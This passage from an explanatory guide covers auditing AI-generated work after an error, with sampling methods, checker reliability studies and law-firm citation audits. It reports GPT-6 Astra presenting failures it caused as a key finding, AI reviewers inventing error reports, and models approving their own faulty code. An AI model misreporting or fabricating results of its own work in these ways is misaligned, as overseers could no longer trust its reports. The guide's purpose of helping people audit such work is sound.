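- security headers, which tell a browser what a page may do
- a limit on repeated login attempts

According to *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin*, a post on xhack-net's personal blog, code from all five agents also let an attacker make the server fetch an address the attacker chose. SecurityWeek reports that code from four of the five accepted orders for a negative number of items, and code from three allowed products with a negative price.

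The Tenzai researchers found no exploitable case of two well-known faults, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query or a web page. Deng and colleagues found injection faults of some kind in 54% of their applications. The Tenzai prompts specified the technology to use, and common tools have built-in defences against these attacks, which may explain part of the difference. An organisation should therefore start from the defect found in its own work, because a published list of typical AI mistakes may not match that work.

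Two smaller studies also found shared weaknesses. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked three assistants to write the same three office scripts. The nine scripts contained 17 types of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in all three assistants' work. The AI reviewer that counted them was instructed to report at most five findings per script, so the true overlap could be larger.

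Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. Two of the patterns make repeated faults harder to find and fix. Agents often write near-identical code in several places instead of sharing one function, so correcting one copy leaves the others wrong. They also tend to suppress error messages, so an organisation can't rely on crashes to locate the other copies.

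### Variant analysis

Security engineers call this search *variant analysis*, which GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* defines as using a known vulnerability as a seed to find similar problems. For example, Deng and colleagues describe an agent that added a check so that only callers with a valid key could use an application's new functions. It didn't apply the check to 11 older functions, one of which transcribed audio, so anyone could still call them.

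1. **Describe the fault in general terms.** A bug report might say that strangers can use the transcription function. The transcription is incidental. The fault is that a function does restricted work without first checking the caller.
2. **Turn the description into a query or test.** Microsoft (2018) describes a tool that converts code into a database, so that an engineer can ask for every function with certain properties. Here the query would list the functions that outsiders can call and remove those that check for a key. It should find the known fault and ignore a corrected version of it.
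3. **Run it over all the code.** This includes other projects. Trail of Bits' *Variant Analysis* warns that repeats are "rarely in the module where you found the first one".
4. **Review the hits.** Some functions are open on purpose, such as the login page. The engineer can exclude these from later runs.
5. **Widen the query.** The engineer relaxes one condition at a time, for example by including functions that check for a key but not whether its owner may see the record. When nearly all the new hits are false alarms, it is time to stop.

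Engineers at Microsoft keep the queries and rerun them periodically. This seems especially worthwhile with AI agents, which may later write the same fault into new code.

The warning from Trail of Bits is consistent with the evidence on clusters because the two concern different things. The cluster studies counted faults of every kind, which are concentrated in code that is difficult or written in a hurry. Variants of one fault occur wherever the habit or instruction that caused it affected the work. Searching by location and searching by pattern can therefore find different defects, and both are worth doing when the fault is serious.

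The query in step 2 looks for missing code, which simpler tools can't do. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a vendor's study in which many of the vulnerabilities were logic or authorisation flaws. Scanners that match known bad code patterns missed them because a missing check leaves no pattern to match.

If nobody can state the fault precisely enough for a query, a *similarity search* may help. It uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes for pieces of text or code so that similar pieces get similar numbers. 8kSec, a security firm, suggests embedding the faulty function and ranking the rest of the code by similarity to that function. A person then reads the ranked code, most similar first.

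### Searching the contract summaries

The same five steps work for prose. In general terms, the notice-period fault is that a summary gives a different length of time from the contract. The company can search for this fault in three ways.

The first is a rule. Software can find each contract that says "three months" near the word "notice" and check whether its summary says "30 days". The second is a comparison with *source fields*, which are facts already stored in a structured form. If staff typed each notice period into a database when the client signed, software can compare all 10,000 entries with the summaries for almost nothing. But the company has to know where the entries came from, because if someone filled the database from the AI summaries, the entries will match even where the summaries are wrong.

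The third is a similarity search, for which the company should embed the contract clause rather than the faulty summary. This finds other contracts with the wording that may have caused the error. Searching with the summary would mostly return good work, because a wrong "30 days' notice" reads exactly like a correct one.

The table shows how the company might widen its search. Each row includes the rows above it, and the results are invented.

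| What the search flags | Flagged | Wrong | Reading cost per additional defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three months" in the contract, "30 days" in the summary | 18 | 17 | $11 |
| Any notice period that differs | 64 | 41 | $19 |
| Any other period that differs, such as a payment term | 310 | 70 | $85 |
| Any other number that isn't in the contract | 2,000 | 80 | $1,690 |

The company should stop after the third row, since a missed defect costs $500. The 2% break-even rate leads to the same decision if the company applies it only to the new hits. In the third row, 29 of the 246 new hits are wrong (12%), compared with 10 of 1,690 (0.6%) in the fourth. The average for the whole fourth row is 4%, which is above break-even only because it includes the defects that the narrower searches had already found.

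Some of the false alarms in the second row would come from contracts with a different notice period for each party. Others would come from converting months to days, because three months can be 89 to 92 days. The written definition of a defect has to state whether "90 days" is close enough to three months.

None of these searches would flag a summary that leaves out the notice period. The company needs a separate rule to flag any contract that has a notice clause but whose summary doesn't mention one. It can also test the whole search with little effort by changing the notice period in copies of 20 correct summaries and counting how many the software flags.

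Because software reads every summary at little cost, the search can also cover the work outside the suspect set.

### Adaptive cluster sampling

A text search needs a description of the fault. If the company has only a random sample containing a few defects it can't explain, it can check the work next to each defect instead. Thompson (1990), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, showed how to do this without biasing the estimate of the total. The method suits things that are rare and clustered, such as a plant that grows in a few patches.

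The company first draws an ordinary random sample. Whenever it finds a defective artifact, it checks that artifact's *neighbours*, using a definition it chose beforehand. If a neighbour is defective, the company checks that one's neighbours too, and continues until a round turns up no new defects.

Combining the neighbours' results with those from the random sample would give far too high a defect rate. Suppose a random sample of 300 summaries contains three defects, two in one batch and one in another, and the company then reads their neighbours, the other summaries in those two batches. All 48 neighbours in the first batch are wrong, and all 49 in the second are right. The company has now read 397 summaries and found 51 defects, or 13%, which would mean almost 1,300 defects in the whole body of work.

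Thompson's correction gives less weight to defects that were easy to find. Call a set of defects that lead to one another a *network*. If a network has k defects, drawing any one of them reveals them all. With a random sample of n from N artifacts, the chance of finding the network is

α = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C again counts the possible choices. The estimated total is the sum of k/α over every network found. This is unbiased because a network adds k/α with probability α and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds k, its true size.

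The ruined batch had a 78% chance of turning up, so it counts as 50/0.78, or about 64 defects. The isolated defect had only a 3% chance, so it counts as 1/0.03, or about 33. The estimated total is 97 defects, close to the 100 you would get by scaling up the original three in 300.

Besides confirming the simple estimate, the extra reading uncovers 48 defects that the company can repair and makes the estimate less variable. Over many random samples, the estimated number of defects in a ruined batch of 50 would have a standard deviation of about 26 with Thompson's method and 40 with the simple count. When defects are scattered, the two estimates are identical, and the company has spent $490 per defect on reading good summaries.

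The formula for α applies to a simple random sample. If the company instead draws one summary from each batch, as in part of its audit plan, the chance of drawing a defective summary from a batch of 50 that contains k defective ones is k/50.

### What counts as a neighbour

AI-generated artifacts can be related in several ways, so a reviewer who finds a fault in one has to choose which others to check. Checking the rest of the batch is easiest, and it suits faults caused by a shared file or a bad run. It helps little when the fault depends on a contract's wording, since two contracts may share a batch only because they arrived on the same day.

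If neighbours are defined as summaries from the same template, each summary has 1,999 of them, too many to check after every defect. In a random sample of 300, about 60 summaries come from each template. If ordinary slips spoil 1% of summaries, each template has a 45% chance of at least one slip in its 60, so the company would read about two of the five templates in full for no good reason. Instead, it could follow up only wrong notice periods, or take a further sample from the template.

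Outputs that look nothing alike may share an error if they are based on the same source document. A model might have used one contract to write a summary, a translation and a paragraph in a report on legal risk. If it misinterpreted a passage of the contract in one of these, it could easily have done so in the other two, and checking them takes minutes. Work based on other contracts from the same law firm is also worth checking, because those contracts probably reuse the same clauses.

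If an agent did the faulty work, the neighbours to check include whatever else it produced in the same conversation and the work of other agents that could read the faulty work, since agents sometimes copy a bad example. For code, Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007) offer a starting point in *Predicting Faults from Cached History*, which they tested on seven software systems. They assumed that faults come in bursts, so after each known fault they marked as suspect the same location, code that programmers had changed at the same time, and recently added code.

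Thompson's estimate requires that if a defect in one summary leads you to read another, a defect in the second would also lead you to read the first. Reading the next ten summaries after each defect breaks this rule, because a defect in a later summary never leads back to an earlier one. Reading the five before and the five after satisfies it.

The company also can't change the definition once it sees where the defects are. It may want to, for example if it finds after the third defect that all three contracts came from the same law firm. It should then follow that lead to repair as many summaries as it can, but estimate the total from the original random sample alone.

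## Who does the checking and what they miss

The contract company's audit plan assumes that a reviewer who reads a defective summary will notice the defect. If reviewers overlook half of the wrong notice periods, a clean sample is much weaker evidence than it seems. An AI checker may also misread the same clauses as the model that wrote the summaries.

### Blind spots and repeated passes

Suppose a checker misses 30% of defects, so a company runs it three times. If every defect has a 30% chance of escaping each pass, independently of the other passes, then 0.3³, or 2.7%, of defects escape all three.

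Now suppose that the checker can't detect 20% of the defects however many passes it makes, and that it misses 12.5% of the others on each pass. On the first pass it misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, which is again 30%. But after three passes it has still missed 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%. The table shows what the company would see if there were 100 defects.

| | New defects in pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Never found |
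|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 70 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| A 20% blind spot | 70 | 9 | 1 | 20 |

If every pass has the same blind spot, the third finds almost nothing, and a manager could easily conclude that the work is clean. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI, suggests that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects, but that is true only if the later passes can find defects that the first one can't.

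### What AI checkers miss

Researchers test checkers by planting known errors. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine. One was a misspelling, one reversed a claim (such as changing "improvements" to "deteriorations"), and one was absurd, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

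| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| Small batches, of 3 and 7 papers | 10 | 30 | 60% |
| Large batches, six of 8 papers each | 48 | 144 | 2.8% |

The first two results are too close to distinguish with so few errors, but the sharp drop in the third is real. In the large batches, the model still produced error reports with page numbers and explanations. The reported errors included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appears in any of the papers.

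The number of papers per request probably doesn't explain the collapse. Each large batch had eight papers, only one more than the small batch, in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. Parekh and colleagues gave the model web links instead of the text, so it may have failed to open the papers and made up the results. They recommend searching each paper for the words the model claims to have found there. This would immediately reveal the squirrel error, but it wouldn't find the 140 errors the model missed.

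Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as peer reviewers. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to the ICLR conference. Each error contradicted something else in the same paper. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up where the results gave 2.25. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the claims.

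When the models received only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described figures they had never seen. The models also gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, including a group that human reviewers scored at 3.4. A favourable review from either model was therefore almost no evidence that a paper was sound.

Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, and AI checkers do much better on some technical work. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed code for computer chips and missed 28 of 504 real bugs that AI had written, or 5.6%, but they rejected about 22% of the correct designs. At that rate, a checker would wrongly flag almost 2,200 of the contract company's good summaries, and clearing them at $20 each would cost about $44,000. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) had a similar result with small diagrams of arguments,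 where an AI reviewer found nearly all the planted defects but objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams.

A model that checks its own work may repeat its mistake. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernised old code and then judged whether the new version behaved like the original. In 262 cases it didn't, and the model that had made the change approved 83 of them (32%). Five models caught nearly all of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. The model that made the most errors caught them all, so a model's skill at producing work is a poor guide to its skill at checking it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models favour their own output.

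Even the strongest recent models produce work that needs careful checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A checker who only compared the report with the recorded results would find the 22% correct and miss that the output limit had caused the failures.

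People miss a lot too. *PRISM* (2026) compared reviews of research papers against a pooled list of critical flaws. Human reviews contained 31% of the flaws, compared with 64% for the AI system Reviewer2. Peer reviewers tend to raise only their main objections, so an employee who compares a short summary with its contract should do better than 31%. Still, the company shouldn't count on the 80% detection rate that Mohl and colleagues assumed for people in their audit calculations, especially at the end of a long day of reading.

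### Measuring a checker with planted defects

The company can test its reviewers with altered copies of correct summaries, just as it can test its text search. An employee changes one fact in each of 100 copies and mixes them into the unread work. If a reviewer finds 80 of them, the reviewer's sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 87%. If the employee plants only 20 and the reviewer finds 16, the estimate is still 80%, but the interval widens to 58% to 92%. To measure fatigue, the employee can spread the copies over the working day and compare morning and afternoon results. The employee has to keep a list of the copies so that none reaches a client.

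If the same reviewer finds 24 real defects, the best estimate is that the work they reviewed contained 24/0.8 = 30, and that six remain.

An overall detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of defect. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), an AI reviewer found 11 of 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts. It caught 5 of 6 wrongly named reporting standards, but only 1 of 9 breaches of style rules and 1 of 5 code defects, most of which weren't visible in the prose. The contract company should therefore plant the kinds of defect it cares about, including summaries with no notice period.

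Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. The twelve models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones, so a test with only planted bugs would have understated the misses by a factor of three. A planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one is in model-generated code that looks right.

Two studies that Parekh and colleagues cite also show a higher detection rate for planted errors than for real ones. Lovering and colleagues found that the best model they tested caught 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents. Son and colleagues tested models on 83 published papers with real errors serious enough for a correction or retraction, and no model found more than 21% of the errors. The documents and tasks also differed, so planting explains at most part of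 the gap.

Real errors can also give a checker more to notice than artificial ones do. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation-checking tools, 79% of the real-world false citations were wrong in more than one respect, such as both author and title, compared with 13% of those made by altering a genuine citation.

The company could reduce this uncertainty by testing its reviewers on real defects, such as the 41 wrong notice periods, before correcting them. But a text search found those 41, so they may be easier to spot than those still undiscovered.

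Whoever runs such a test also needs to check the answer key. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models at first seemed to miss 30–50% of one group of bugs, largely because of faults in the simulations that decided which designs were wrong. An apparent false alarm may also be a real defect that nobody planted. Lovering and colleagues reviewed models' reports of unplanted problems and found that most were genuine.

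### Estimating what two checkers missed

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of undiscovered defects without planting any. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues brought the method to software by treating the defects each inspector found as a catch.

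Suppose two reviewers read the same summaries separately. One finds 30 defects and the other finds 25, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 30, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also finds two-thirds of all defects, the 25 are two-thirds of the total:

Estimated total = (30 × 25) / 20 = 37.5

Together the reviewers found 35 different defects, so the estimate implies that both missed two or three.

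The estimate of 37.5 defects is too low if the two reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If neither reviewer can see 20% of the defects, the estimate covers only the other 80%. The true total is then about 47, and 12 defects remain undetected.

Data from Song show how far off capture-recapture can be. Song's experiment on AI reviewers used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks. In one comparison, a new session of the same model found 56 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Capture-recapture would put the total at 56 × 64/35, or about 102, and the number missed by both at 17. The actual number missed by both was 65. The estimated total was a third too low even though the two models came from different companies.

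Bad record-keeping usually makes the estimate too high. If the two contract reviewers describe five shared defects so differently that nobody notices they are the same, the overlap falls from 20 to 15 and the estimated total rises to 50. False alarms have a similar effect, so someone has to remove them before doing the calculation.

The method also fails when two checkers find no defects in common. If one finds only wrong dates and the other only wrong amounts, the formula divides by zero, even though together they may have found nearly every defect.

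### Making the second check more independent

The easiest change is to start a new session, so that the checker doesn't see the conversation that produced the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) scored reviews on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is too close to 28.6% to show a difference. A new session may therefore do little more than avoid the harm from asking again in the old one.

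Using a different model can help more. In Song's later experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, however, so part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Claude scored higher on code and GPT-5.4 on documents. A cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no advantage over Claude checking its own work. (An automatic program decided which errors each review had found, and nobody audited its decisions by hand.)

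Adding more models soon stops helping, because models from different companies share errors, as Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine AI judges was 0.391. The design effect converts this into a number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. With the same average correlation (0.391), a thousand judges would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones even when they all agreed.

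Checkers can also share a mistake because they share instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items that a different, cheaper kind of model had confidently gotten wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected, possibly because the same written criteria led all the models to the same wrong answer. A second model won't settle whether "90 days" is an acceptable version of "three months" if the contract company's definition of a defect leaves that unclear.

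Checking with a different method gives more independence than checking with a different model. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested a rule-based program and AI judges on the same evidence about research claims. The program found all 553 planted faults, while the judges found 62%, or 58% when given a calculator. One judge accepted 84.75 where the claim required at least 84.77. Rules have an advantage in such a test because people write them to catch particular faults, but the rules may miss faults that nobody thought of.

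Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how much one type of test misses in AI-written planning programs, which might find the cheapest set of delivery routes. The tests change the numbers given to a program and check that the answer moves in the right direction. For example, a bigger budget should never make the best plan worse. The tests flagged none of the correct programs and caught 56% of the main kinds of error. Li and Hai also prove that no test of this type can detect certain errors, such as a missing limit that makes no difference in any case tested.

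The contract is the most useful independent evidence for checking a contract summary. A reviewer who reads the summary first may see in the contract what they expect to see, so they should write down the notice period from the contract before opening the summary. If the error began with a bad scan, the reviewer also needs the original document, because otherwise they would read the same blurred number as the model.

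The company could also hire an outside firm, as the law firm Butler Snow did after its lawyers filed invented citations. Outsiders have less reason to explain an error away as a one-off. But if they use the company's own AI model and prompts, their review adds little beyond formal approval.

| Second check | What it can add | What both checks may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new session | Freedom from the earlier conversation | Anything the model misunderstands |
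| Different model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Clauses that most models misread |
| Rule or calculation | Every instance of a fault that the rule covers | Faults that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Source documents | Errors that look plausible in the finished work | Errors in the sources themselves |
| Human expert | Judgement about whether the work answers the right question | Rare defects in long, repetitive work |
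| Outside firm | Less interest in a clean result | Records that the client doesn't hand over |

### Work that a computer can check completely

Some work doesn't need to be sampled, because a computer can check all of it. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a program verifies each step. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, far more than any reviewer could read reliably. But within hours, mathematicians reported that the Lean code compiled, which means that Lean had accepted the steps. Correlated errors don't weaken this kind of check, because if Claude had made the same false step in a thousand places, Lean would have rejected all of them.

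Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one people meant. Suppose the contract company wants proof that a program sorts its contracts by renewal date, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in date order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement. The statement should also have required the output to contain every contract from the input.

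People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof but can still require expertise. When OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, the company also appointed physicists to review it, and they affirmed the result (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). Unlike Lean, a physicist can judge whether the definitions in such a proof describe the intended theory.

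Ordinary programs can also pass an automatic check while doing the wrong job. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) had models write programs to analyse electricity grids. Engineers then reviewed programs that had produced the right number. They confirmed that 88% of those generated with one method had carried out the requested analysis, compared with 66% for a simpler method. Similarly, the contract company's software can check that every number in a summary appears somewhere in the contract, but a summary that gives the 30-day payment term as the notice period would still pass.

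If an AI also writes the formal statements, it may misread many requirements in the same way, and Lean will accept a valid proof of each wrong statement. A company with a thousand such proofs no longer has to audit their steps, but it still has to audit the statements. It can sample them by batch and template, as it would the contract summaries.

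## What wider audits found after a first error

Several organisations have found AI errors in one piece of work and then checked others. Most documented cases come from law firms, because opposing lawyers read a firm's filings and a judge can make the firm explain a mistake in public. Some of these reviews found errors in half of the other work, and some found none.

### A shared tool and a single lawyer

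In January 2023 the news site Futurism reported that CNET was quietly publishing AI-written finance articles, and then found errors in one of them. According to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, CNET had used an in-house tool to help write 77 articles since November, about 1% of what it published in that time. One article gave the interest earned in a year on $10,000 at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. The finance team that had published the articles reread all 77. According to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*, 41 of them (53%) had corrections.

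That percentage depends heavily on what CNET counted as a defect. Its editor said that only a "small number" of articles needed substantial correction. Others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or wording that senior editors found vague, and some contained phrases copied from elsewhere. CNET didn't say how many errors were serious. If five articles had serious errors, the serious defect rate would be about 6%. CNET also published no comparison with articles that people had written unaided, some of which editors would surely have found vague too.

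Editors had outlined every article and edited every draft, so an editor had also missed each error. CNET said that either an editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed the copied phrases. The same lapses could have affected other articles the same editors worked on, outside the 77.

The law firm Butler Snow had a very different result. In May 2025, it was defending a former Alabama prisons commissioner when lawyers for the prisoner suing him reported that some of its citations seemed invented. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) lists five false citations in two motions. A partner had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two arguments and added its answers to a colleague's drafts. The colleague corrected typing errors and filed the motions without looking up the cases.

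Butler Snow first checked the rest of the case and nine filings from three other cases, which it had done by the court hearing five days after the judge demanded an explanation. It then widened the review to every filing on which any of five lawyers had appeared in Alabama's federal courts, or the federal appeals court above them, since April 2023, when the lawyers joined the firm. Butler Snow (2025) told the court that its staff went through the records of 52 cases and checked every citation in the 40 that had any. It also paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the same 40 cases separately, and 28 Morgan Lewis lawyers verified more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Neither firm found another fabrication.

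The two causes explain much of the contrast. One tool drafted all 77 of CNET's articles, and one team edited them. At Butler Snow, the false citations came from a partner who broke the firm's rules and said he had used unverified AI citations only twice. The same lawyers worked on many of the other filings, but ChatGPT apparently hadn't supplied the citations in those. Before the audit, however, the firm had little evidence of that beyond the partner's own statement.

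The Butler Snow case is a counterexample to the reasoning behind arXiv's one-strike rule, which treats an invented reference as a sign that nobody checked the rest. The colleague told the court that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors added, yet the other filings were sound. The head of the group said that he and the partner took most such citations from earlier briefs. This is safer than asking a chatbot, although it could spread a false citation once one got into an old brief.

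### What a zero means

Butler Snow's count of zero comes from a review of every filing in a set of 330, so it has no sampling error. It can still be wrong if the reviewers missed something, and it doesn't cover filings outside that set.

Checking whether a case exists is almost mechanical, but deciding whether a real case supports an argument takes judgement. Suppose each firm would notice 60% of the real cases that a brief misused, independently of the other. Both firms would then miss a single misused case 16% of the time (0.4²), but they would miss all of five misused cases only about once in 10,000 times. The two clean reviews are therefore very strong evidence against a pattern of false citations, and weaker evidence against a single one.

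Butler Snow counted a citation as false if the source didn't exist, or if AI seemed to have invented the point of law, "as distinguished from likely human error". A reviewer who found a real case cited for the wrong point therefore had to guess whether a person or a chatbot was to blame, although the error misleads a judge just as much either way. Morgan Lewis reported finding no real source cited for a point it didn't support, a test that doesn't depend on who made the error.

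The review left out the lawyers' filings in state courts and in federal trial courts elsewhere. The gap was a practical one, since the head of the group was due at a hearing in a Georgia federal court the day after the Alabama one. The review also covered only legal citations, although the partner told the court that he had used ChatGPT for background on witnesses and for a survey of prison policies. Even a perfect citation check could have missed a false fact from one of those searches. The period reviewed was more than long enough, since the partner said he began using AI tools in about March 2024.

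The New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reported on a much smaller set of work, an emergency motion it had filed in a bankruptcy case. Opposing lawyers found errors in the motion in April 2026. The firm listed about three dozen errors over three pages, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Some were clerical mistakes that the firm did not attribute to AI.

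Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell reread all its filings in the matter and found clerical errors in others, but none it believed were AI-related. The bankruptcy case had opened on 8 April and the firm wrote its letter on 18 April, so the review covered only ten days of filings in that court. As at Butler Snow, the finding depended on the firm's own judgment of which errors came from AI.

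In Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm admits that its citation review missed both the AI errors and other errors that seemed at least partly manual. Motions in other cases may have gone through the same review, so they could also contain errors. Rereading a sample of them would have shown whether the review had failed once or often. The press accounts mention no such check, although the firm may have made one privately.

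### Reviews that started too late or too small

The narrowest check after a first error covers the rest of the same document, and some lawyers have skipped even that. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, a court-appointed official questioned two citations in a brief that K&L Gates had filed with another firm. The lawyers removed those two and filed a corrected version that still contained other fabrications. The two firms had to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs.

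*The Mistake Will Not Recur*, on the legal humour site Lowering the Bar, describes another lawyer who blamed an AI tool for misattributed quotations and promised that the mistake would not recur. Two sentences later, the lawyer gave a string of citations, some of them bogus. The rest of the brief was full of bogus citations too. Both lawyers had treated the errors that someone pointed out as the only ones.

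At Gordon Rees, one of the largest US law firms, the first warning reached only the lawyer who had made the mistake. In August 2025, opponents in a hospital's bankruptcy case complained that she had filed a motion with fabricated quotations. Gordon Rees (2025) later told the court that she filed two more papers five days after the complaint, one of which attributed the problem to inadvertent citation errors. The opponents said these papers contained more false citations. The firm's managers learned of the matter only when the judge issued an order two days later.

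Gordon Rees then listed every court filing that the lawyer had prepared at the firm and checked the citations in Westlaw, a legal database. It found problems in only one other filing, from a Georgia state court, which managers already knew about. The firm could have tested its reviewers by leaving that filing unmarked among the others and seeing whether they caught the problems. The firm also paid the $55,721 that its opponents had claimed in legal fees. The judge decided that the firm "took reasonable steps" and did not fine it, according to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*.

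In February 2026, opposing lawyers accused Gordon Rees of filing another brief with AI errors. The lawyer from the bankruptcy case had left the firm by November, so if the accusation is right, someone else was probably responsible. Even a correct audit of one lawyer's filings can give no information about her colleagues' work. As with Waymo's later school-bus incidents, the same kind of failure may have had a new cause.

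The second accusation against Gordon Rees is weaker evidence of a high error rate than it seems. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) points out that after a first scandal, opponents will suspect AI whenever something in the firm's filings looks wrong. More people are therefore looking for errors in its filings than in those of a firm with a clean reputation.

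A small Mississippi firm, Watson & Norris, made a more serious mistake by not rechecking its filings after its first error. In March 2025 an opposing lawyer questioned an associate's citations, and the firm traced the problem to unverified AI output. All three lawyers involved took a course on AI ethics, and the firm limited its staff to approved tools. On 11 August the associate filed two more briefs with AI errors, in separate cases against the power company Entergy, according to *Oops Again!* (2025), a post on a Mississippi blog. In a third case, *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a memorandum cited one case that didn't exist and misdescribed three others, according to a post on LexBlog.

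The firm in *Billups* began to review its filings only after the judge demanded an explanation. *Lazy and Sanctioned* (2025), a post on a legal blog, reports that the firm found ten cases with unverified or inaccurate citations. The firm had almost six weeks to prepare for the hearing, but one partner was still learning of new cases that morning. The judge also knew from her own court's work that one of the firm's statements about its other cases was wrong.

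In December she ordered the three lawyers to audit every substantive filing that the associate had signed since becoming an attorney at the firm. They had to report every invented case, misdescribed holding and correction, and each had to swear to having personally reviewed all the filings. This search was much wider than the one Sullivan & Cromwell reported, but the people doing it had either made the errors or failed to catch them. The oath gave them a strong reason to be thorough, though it didn't make them better at noticing misdescribed holdings.

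The order does not cover work that the associate drafted but did not sign, or briefs that a partner approved for someone else. The partner who signed the *Billups* memorandum had not read the cases it cited, so his approval of other work is little assurance that it is accurate.

### Testing the decision rule

Under the earlier rule, an organisation should usually read a few suspect artifacts first, and audit the whole set if the expected defect rate is above break-even. The table applies this rule to what each organisation knew when it had to decide how far to check.

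| Organisation | What it knew | What the rule suggests | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | One tool had helped write all 77 articles | Read a few, then probably all | Read all 77 |
| Butler Snow | A partner admitted using ChatGPT for two motions | Read a sample of the group's filings, then decide | Read nine filings, then every filing in the chosen courts |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Its citation review had failed | Read everything in the matter, and sample other work that had the same review | Read everything in the matter |
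| Gordon Rees | A lawyer had filed false citations and denied using AI | Read all her filings | Read all her filings |
| Watson & Norris | An associate had used AI without checking it | Sample her filings in March, and read them all after another error | Trained its lawyers and restricted their AI tools, then began a review after a judge intervened |

At CNET, a very small sample would have been enough to justify the full audit. If 40 of the other 76 articles needed correction, a random sample of five would have included at least one of them 98% of the time. But if only five of the 76 were seriously wrong, the same sample would have missed all five 70% of the time. With so few articles, the full audit was a good choice. Assuming a rough guess of $100 per article, rereading all 76 costs $7,600, which is worthwhile if each of five serious errors would otherwise cost more than $1,520.

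Suppose there was a 20% chance that the Butler Snow partner used ChatGPT habitually and had put false citations in one in ten of the group's filings. Nine clean filings, chosen at random, would lower that probability only to about 9%, so the firm was right to continue. After 59 clean filings, the probability would be about 0.05%, so on these numbers the firm had most of the information it needed long before it had read all 330.

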